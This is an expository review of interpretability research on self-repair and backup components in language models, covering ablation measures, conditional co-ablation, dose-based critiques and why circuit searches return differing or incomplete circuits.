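*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers score the model by its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, early heads detect the name that occurs twice and pass this information to later heads, which steer attention away from that name. Three name-mover heads then attend from the last token to the other name and copy it to the output. When the researchers removed the name-movers, other heads that had contributed little, called backup name-movers, began to copy the name instead.

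Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the hand-over again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin.

| | Intact model | Three name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name-movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three heads directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so the rest of the network compensates for about 89 per cent of their direct contribution. About half of this compensation comes from the documented backup heads (1.11) and about half from the other 133 heads (1.16).

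One likely source is the two negative heads among the 133. They suppress names the model already predicts, as McDougall and colleagues found in their copy suppression study, so they subtract less once the name-movers are gone. Backups instead copy more, and one went from +0.07 to +0.21. Gong and colleagues report only the total for the 133 heads, so the share from reduced suppression is unknown.

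They also tested whether the model needs the backups' response. After removing the name-movers, they froze the eight backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about a quarter of the loss the network had compensated for, and only half of the rise in the backups' direct contribution. Other components probably compensated for the frozen backups.

### Whole layers compensate without dropout

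McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures agreed well only in the last layers.

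*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* shows in detail some cases where ablating one attention layer increased the direct effect of one later attention layer and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The later MLP layers mostly lowered the logit of the predicted token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. That token's logit still fell on average, so the compensation was only partial.

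McGrath and colleagues trained this model without dropout or random layer skipping, so compensation can arise without the random removal that Vigouroux and Sharkey used to get two working copies. The compensating layer may not be a copy of the removed one, because McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's effect on the predicted token, not how the layer worked.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

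Both of those studies used special prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead used a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text. They ablated each of the model's heads in turn, replacing its output with the output it gave on unrelated text. Removing many of these heads hurt the model less than their direct effects would predict. The same was true of many later-layer heads in other model families and sizes.

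A head tends to be useful on only a few tokens, so an average over all text hides most of what it does. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was still partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the network overcompensated for the missing head, and the prediction improved. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the damage from removing it.

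Researchers have identified two contributors to this self-repair. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream and may account for about 30 per cent of the repair. Heads in Pythia's last layer also show self-repair, and the final normalisation is the only thing downstream of them. The second is a small set of neurons whose outputs oppose those of earlier components. Like negative heads, these neurons subtract less once the component they oppose is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

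They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair. More speculatively, they suggested that each layer may refine a running prediction, with self-repair as a side effect of this ordinary processing. If so, the network would not need backup components.

### Removing the known heads first

A perfect backup cannot show up when researchers ablate one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction, which in simplified form is

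answer = q + (1 − q) b

Here q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are removed, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q is 1, setting b to zero does not change the answer, and the slope of the answer with respect to b is also zero. Both results are the same for a component that never affects the answer, so the backup can be distinguished from such a component only when q is 0.

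Conditional co-ablation measures how much removing each candidate head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed. The score is the second change minus the first. Output here means the logits of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the method doesn't require the right answer.

The subtraction keeps heads that are always important from ranking as backups. A head whose removal moves the output by 1.0 in both conditions scores 0, while a backup whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08. Ranking by the second measurement alone would put the always-important head first.

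Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small that are not name-movers and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
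| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads in the ranking, and six are among the first 20. The labels are also not independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers and seeing which heads then contributed more. Ranking heads by that change in direct contribution gives an AUC of 0.971.

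#### Matched controls and frozen normalisation

The backups' response depends on which heads are missing. Because removing any three heads disturbs the model, Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups simply react to disturbance. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name-movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in the output, and depth of the heads. On new prompts, removing these sets gave AUCs of about 0.40, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for the name-movers. Removing unrelated heads along with the name-movers also lowered the AUC, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

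Normalisation could also have explained the growth. Gong and colleagues tested this by reusing the intact model's normalisation factors in the ablated runs. The backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads went from about zero to clearly negative. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because rescaling had made unrelated heads look more like backups than they were.

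#### Beyond one circuit

Only this circuit has documented labels for its backup heads, so the evidence for other cases is indirect and weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of main heads, using three prompt templates for each, then froze other heads individually to measure how much of the repair each one carried. The co-ablation score agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the main induction heads plus ten heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the main heads plus ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70. Choosing the ten heads with a gradient method that uses only the intact model gave a factor of 6.86.

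The method also needs someone to supply the main heads, so it can't find a pair of mutual backups from scratch.

### Counterweights and the size of the intervention

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components were already pushing against the removed one in the intact model, and that ablation releases this push. They also argue that standard ablations change the signal by uncontrolled amounts, so researchers see only one arbitrary point of a continuous response.

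One study tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

#### What dose an ablation delivers

If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting the neuron to a value v delivers the dose

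λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

If the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, m is 4. Zero ablation then gives the true statement a dose of 2 × 4/(−2) = −4 and the false one a dose of +4. This sets the neuron further towards "false" than either statement does, rather than removing its signal. Average ablation gives a dose of 0 if the average is 4. But for a pair with activations 4.1 and 3.9, an average of 4.3 gives the true statement a dose of 3. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, average ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. With resampled ablation, the dose is near +1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind.

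#### The test

To choose the dose themselves, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a series of values between +1 and −1, and some beyond. At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict, by giving it the value it would have on the partner statement and recording the loss of margin. A component that switches on after damage should stay at its resting level until the core's signal falls far enough, and then rise. A component with a fixed connection to the core should respond in proportion:

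contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the connection. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own term of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73, so its contribution to the margin is −0.33 − 0.73 × dose. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −1.06 and works against the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call it a backup, although it follows the same formula at every dose.

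Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line on the doses +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of at most 9 per cent of the unit's range. γ tended to be larger in size where the unit's incoming weights were more closely aligned with the core's outgoing weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports a connection that exists before any ablation, but the alignment tracked a unit's ordinary effect in the intact model just as well, so it isn't specific to γ.

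The two test doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the response flattens and the law fails. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units by the words they affect, such as neurons that promote or suppress words for truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is little evidence about networks in general. They say they cannot rule out a component that has almost no connection in the intact model and activates only after ablation.

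#### The same test on the name-completion circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, with pairs of prompts in which the two names were exchanged. They used two of the three name-mover heads as the core. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come later in the network, seven followed the law, all with a negative γ. The negative head that McDougall and colleagues had analysed had a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest, which belonged to a backup head. Another negative head had a curved response at first, but the response became linear once the researchers also controlled the first negative head.

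Average ablation of the two name-movers gave a typical dose of about 0, as intended. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8 per cent of prompt pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other.

### Weighing the two accounts

The dose critique is right that the backups are not dormant, since they already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues reduced the name-movers' outputs in steps, measured the average backup, and found no threshold at which the backups switch on.

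| Share of the name-movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to normal | Margin lost by also removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both columns rise by nearly equal steps, as a fixed connection predicts.

The critique does not show that the compensation is an artefact of the ablation method. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with zero, average, resampled and random Gaussian replacements, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. The ranking should have changed more if uncontrolled doses had produced it. The 16 matched sets also moved the output about as far as the name-movers did, without activating the backups. Both results are consistent with specific connections between the name-movers and the backups, which the dose account also requires.

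However, "counterweight" is a misleading name for the backups, because Ahmad and colleagues define it by the slope alone. A head whose contribution is 0.15 − 0.08λ has a negative slope, yet it adds 0.07 to the right answer's margin in the intact model and 0.15 when the core's signal is gone. The documented backups behave like this. Removing all eight from the intact model lowers the margin by 0.30, so together they help. The Gemma neuron, by contrast, works against the verdict until the core's signal is reversed. Classifying by slope therefore groups heads that stop suppressing with heads that copy more, which McDougall and colleagues had good reason to keep apart.

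Co-ablation has the opposite limitation. It finds components that gain influence and misses those that compensate by losing it. For example, removing a negative head should change the output less once the name-movers are gone, so the head's score should be negative. In the name-completion task, the head with the steepest slope compensates by losing influence.

The two studies also report different results for individual heads. Gong and colleagues present one backup as a clear example because its direct contribution triples after ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head, but they changed two name-movers instead of three, exchanged names instead of deleting outputs, and measured total instead of direct effects, so the results need not conflict. It is unclear how many of the eight backups respond strongly enough to matter on their own.

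### Removing two or three features together

Joint ablations test whether components can compensate for one another's removal. On the name-completion task, removing the three name-movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. A joint effect larger than the sum, called super-additivity or synergy, is expected when components can compensate for one another.

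Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. He used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activations into features, many of which match known biological pathways. He then removed one, two or three features at a time and measured the change in features near the output. The ratio for three features is

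R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where d is the change in a later feature divided by its usual variation. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add.

In an earlier study, Kendiukhov found that the joint effect of two features was typically 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For triples from the same pathway, the average ratio was 0.59. So if each feature alone has an effect of 1, two together have an effect of about 1.5 and three about 1.8. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry redundant copies of the same information.

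#### How to read a ratio below 1

A ratio below 1 does not establish that. For example, the next layer could combine two exact copies, each with an activation of 1, in three different ways.

| How the next layer combines the copies | Lost without one | Lost without both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them: h₁ + h₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Caps the sum at 1: min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Needs both: max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

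The copies are identical in all three rows, and two unrelated units with the same activations would give the same ratios. The ratio reflects how later layers combine the components. A ratio below 1 means that removing one component already does part of the damage that removing the other would do.

In Geneformer, a ratio below 1 could arise without any copies. Each triple contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so one may have helped to produce the next. If the features form such a chain, removing two or three of them does no more damage than removing one, which gives a ratio of 0.5 for a pair and 0.33 for a triple. The formula also adds the absolute values of the individual effects, so effects in opposite directions lower the ratio. If one feature raises the target by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.3, their joint effect in a purely additive network is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.25. The ratio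 also falls if removing one feature already reduces the target to zero, because removing another cannot reduce it further.

The one triple that mixed two pathways, DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the others. If the low ratios came from copies of pathway information, this triple should have been closer to 1, although the two processes are biologically related. The test covered only eight triples in one model, and the more useful result is the near-absence of synergy. Backups should produce ratios above 1, so this suggests that the tested features rarely acted as backups for one another.

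### When compensation comes from a second copy

A component can look useless under ablation even when the network uses it. Removing the three name-movers lowers the model's score by only 0.28 out of 2.57, yet they write most of the answer in the intact model. A head that matters on 2 per cent of tokens will barely affect an average over all text, and repair can cancel breakage. Joint ablation can expose the first case, but only if it includes the right partners. The eight backups have a ratio of 0.8 among themselves, and the excess appears only when the name-movers are removed too.

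Compensation is equally weak evidence of a copy, since a normalisation factor, a negative head or an erasing neuron can compensate without performing the missing computation. To show that the compensating component is a duplicate, researchers have to compare what it reads and writes with what the removed component read and wrote. For the name-completion task, this comparison suggests duplication. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads attend from the last token to the indirect object 5.8 times as strongly as other heads.

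They also searched the intact model for heads that attend to that name and copy it. The three strongest were the three name-movers. They picked five of the weaker ones, three of which were documented backups. Ahmad and colleagues also count a fourth as a backup. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers, freezing these five heads reduced the margin more than freezing matched controls did (0.51 against 0.13). So at least some backups use the same mechanism as the name-movers, but more weakly and with different weights.

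No comparable check supports the Hydra effect in the factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later attention layer only restores the answer's logit or also replaces features that other layers would have used. They say that settling this would take further experiments with several ablations at once.

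## What searches for circuits find

Co-ablation can find a backup only after someone has identified the main heads, but a circuit search starts from the whole network and looks for a small set of components and connections that can still do the task. Whether it finds duplicates depends on which circuit properties it selects for.

### How a search works

Researchers treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. This graph of GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges. To cut an edge, researchers replace the activation that passes along it with zero or with its value on a corrupted prompt, altered so that the original answer no longer follows.

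The methods differ in how they choose which edges to cut. ACDC works backwards from the output, tries cutting each edge in turn, and leaves it out if this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP give every edge a switch and train the switches to keep the answers right with few edges on.

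A good circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. It is faithful if it suffices alone, with every other edge cut. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score this as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, C is the circuit, G the full network and ∅ the network with every edge cut. If the full network has a margin of 4, the empty one 0 and the circuit 3, the score is 0.75. It can exceed 1, because some of the missing edges may have worked against the right answer.

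A complete circuit contains everything the network uses for the task. Researchers usually check completeness by cutting the circuit's edges and testing whether the rest of the network fails at the task. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges, though in practice researchers report the share of the network's edges that the circuit keeps.

### Why the smallest circuit keeps one of two copies

Suppose a network has two branches, A and B, each with one edge from the input and one edge to the output. Both branches have an activation of 1, and the output is min(1, A + B). Either branch alone gives the right output of 1, so the output works as an OR gate.

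A search in the style of ACDC might first try cutting the edge from A to the output. This changes nothing, so the search removes the edge. Cutting the edge from B to the output would now lower the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps that edge and ends with B's two edges. If it had tried B first, it would have ended with A's. Trainable switches also favor keeping only one branch, because both branches together use four edges and either one alone uses two.

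Gradient-based scores can miss both copies. With both branches working, A + B is 2, and a small change to either branch has no effect on min(1, A + B), so both copies score zero, like an edge that does nothing. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the normal one. In this example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each branch scores 0.5. But researchers usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, and one branch is enough to reach it, so the other can still be left out.

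B's two edges are faithful and minimal but not complete, since A still gives the right answer when they are removed. Both branches together are faithful and complete but not minimal. No circuit in this network meets all three criteria.

A circuit can also pass the completeness check while leaving out most of a duplicate branch. Suppose branches A and B are each a chain of ten edges. A circuit made of all of A plus one edge of B performs the task on its own, and cutting its eleven edges breaks both chains, so the rest of the network fails. A circuit made of all of B plus one edge of A passes in the same way, yet the two circuits share only two of the 20 edges. A stricter check would cut the same edge from the circuit and from the full network and compare the results. If that edge is in A, the first circuit fails but the full network still performs the task through B.

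### Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied stochastic collapse) deliberately searched for alternative circuits. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, then ran it again with a penalty on every edge in that circuit. On the name-completion task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of grammatical agreement, overlap ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent and accuracy from 91 to 100 per cent.

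The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the circuits from two runs with different random starts overlapped by 18 to 26 per cent. The circuits also used many of the same nodes. On the name task their nodes overlapped by 64 per cent, though random sets of nodes that large would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Other methods were unstable too. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tried the heads within a layer, which doesn't affect the model's computation, and just 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run appeared in every run. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the search had only to favour the right name, and by 34 per cent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every token. The search therefore has more freedom when it targets a narrow task than when it has to match the network's full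 behaviour.

Twenty penalised searches on the name task found circuits averaging about 930 edges each. In total, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90 per cent accuracy, so the circuits differed mostly in edges that added little to them.

#### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest working part of the core and found three edges that reach 86.7 per cent. They run from the input to the first row of units, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. This is the negative head that McDougall and colleagues analysed.

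This circuit can do the task alone, but probably in a way that the intact model does not. The only edge into the head supplies the content it copies. The head gets no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower the wrong name's score more. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to the predicted name and lowers its score.

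Cutting any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or above, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. When they banned all three, no search on the full task reached 80 per cent accuracy. Searches did find small working circuits when they split the prompts by the order of the names. This is weak evidence of an alternative, because the right name is always in the same position within each group, so a circuit can choose it by position without detecting which name is repeated.

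#### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits that overlap little. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. They assume that the full model's top logit leads by at least γ on every prompt, and that reducing the network to a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, with δ < γ/2. The lead can then shrink by at most 2δ, so the prediction does not change. They also assume that there are two edge sets that overlap little and whose summed contributions nearly match. The conclusion that two different circuits make the same predictions follows easily, because they assume the redundancy.

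The proof uses a counting argument that if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce nearly the same output. It counts one edge for each head and each MLP layer, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 Small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Suppose each prompt has two relevant logits, each with 100 distinguishable values. Twelve prompts then allow 100²⁴ outputs, or about 2¹⁵⁹, which is too many for the argument to guarantee a match. Even if two circuits match each other, neither has to match the full model, and the proof relies on the assumption about δ for that.

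### Every subset of twelve neurons

Other studies change a group of neurons and show that the model's answer changes. The AI company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. He didn't test Goodfire's neurons, but built similar groups of 12 in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each group was small enough for him to measure all 4,096 of its subsets.

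Yavuz's questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to work out the intermediate answer (Simba) before the final one (Scar). He replaced the neurons' activations at the last token with their values on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This reversed the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons from the same layers never did.

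The smallest subset that reversed the answer had one to eight neurons. The group contained two such subsets with no neuron in common in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

These alternatives were commoner when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger one. The neurons' effects came close to adding, and simple addition explains the pattern. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, a margin of 2 takes five neurons to reverse, and a group of 12 has room for two separate sets of five. A margin of 4 takes nine, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Separate alternatives therefore need a group whose total effect is about twice the margin. (The measured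 effects fell slightly short of adding, which lowers this requirement a little.)

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the confident cases also involved different questions from the others. He identified the separate subsets by their margins and did not check the text the model would write. The addition argument also limits what we can conclude about duplicates from these subsets, because both can push the answer over a threshold even if neither can compute it. Part of that push is disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin.

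Another of his experiments, on capital cities, shows how misleading a random control can be. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their values on questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they apparently carried no information about the particular city.

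### One mechanism behind many circuits

Searches can return different circuits even when the network has a single mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which the input is A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model has to predict D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training text. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran three extractions, each on fresh data, for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

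The differences between circuits from different bands are weak evidence of specialisation, because extractions from the same band also differed. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6 per cent, and two extractions from the same band overlapped by only 38.5 per cent. Of the edges that a model's circuits used in just one band, about 90 per cent appeared in only one of the three extractions.

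Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the band-specific edges to the edges common to all conditions and measured accuracy on every band. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 per cent of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges common to all five. They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. The prediction then matched the other prompt's answer in at least 94 per cent of cases in the four larger models, and in about 47 per cent in the smallest, which often fails the task anyway. Swaps within a band gave nearly identical rates.

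Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the rest. ACDC, unlike DiscoGP, does not favour circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. If ACDC had dropped a complete spare, as in the OR example, the spare should have kept working. Either these models have no such spare for copying, or the circuits already include the duplicates.

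A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges researchers keep when they run it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. For the common core, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the chosen edges. Two different circuits can therefore look equally good when the accuracy comes from the unchosen edges.

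A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave the same result, with gains on other bands at 94 to 99 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether the model specialises at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

### Several mechanisms behind one circuit

The opposite error is also possible. Rai and colleagues ran a single EAP-IG search on an equal mix of examples from two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they combined addition with entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box.

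| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both addition and entity binding, although neither single-task circuit transfers to the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

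The same may happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example sentences with three names instead of two, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one circuit worked on the other variant, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. In the remaining 7, neither circuit worked on the other variant.

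One method for separating merged mechanisms is to score every edge on each example, cluster the examples by their scores, and then search for a circuit in each cluster. This separated examples of different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it separated the variants in all 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other, and in 4 of them the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groupings showed a boundary in 2 of the 7. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

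Two mechanisms are duplicates only if both reach the right answer on the same inputs. The circuit for addition cannot replace the one that recalls boxes, so the network loses a skill if it loses either.

### The experiment that separates the two readings

When two searches return different circuits, the network may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found two descriptions of one mechanism. The amount of overlap between the circuits is not enough to tell which.

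| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, penalised search (Chen and colleagues) | 4% | Both 100% accurate on the task |
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, different bands (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 37% | 88% accurate on own band, 86% on others |
| Variants of one task, neither circuit transferring (Rai and colleagues) | 45% (median) | Each fails on the other variant |

The methods and circuit sizes differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the circuits that overlap most are the ones that can't replace each other.

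Testing each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative, provided the test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the correct answer is copied from earlier in the prompt or comes from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six, removing the later layers' attention heads damaged only copying, and removing those layers' feed-forward units damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

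The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, and their rule-specific edges didn't help on the other rule, where they gave −6 per cent of the gain they gave on their own rule. The equivalent figure for transfer across frequency bands was 81 to 99 per cent. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, which makes the negative result on the copying task more credible, and the evidence for that task favours one mechanism.

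This control covers mechanisms that handle different inputs. Two copies that handle the same inputs would pass every transfer test, just as a single mechanism would. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that only ablating several circuits could show that the model itself is redundant. For two circuits such as those of Chen and colleagues, one can first cut the edges that only circuit A uses, then those that only circuit B uses, and finally both groups.

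| What the network contains | Cut A's own edges | Cut B's own edges | Cut both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working copies | Works | Works | Fails |
| One common core with optional extras | Works | Works | Works |
| One mechanism that needs both sets | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the joint cut distinguishes the first two rows. For the name task, the 11 shared edges are enough on their own, which suggests the common core. But running a core alone is a different test from leaving it in an otherwise working network.

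### What a minimal explanation leaves out

The OR problem affects any method that breaks a network into parts and explains each output with as few of them as possible. Such a method can account perfectly for every output and still miss a mechanism that would produce the output on its own. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method missed parts of their toy transformer's two copying mechanisms for this reason. Deleting the parts in a minimal explanation may therefore fail to remove the behaviour.

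Chen and colleagues recommend reading a discovered circuit as one valid realisation among many. Yavuz similarly treats a group of neurons that changes an answer as proof that one sufficient intervention exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes accidental edges, but it can also leave out a copy. If each of three runs keeps one of two copies at random, one copy will always have a majority and the other will be discarded. Keeping every edge that any run selected would include both copies three times in four, but it would also include all the accidental edges.

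Repeating a search with a fixed order does not help find duplicates, because it drops the same copy every time. Cutting the first circuit out of the network and searching what remains works better. If a second circuit works there, the network has a spare that the first search left out. If none does, a copy may still exist, because the cut may have removed an edge that the copy needs.
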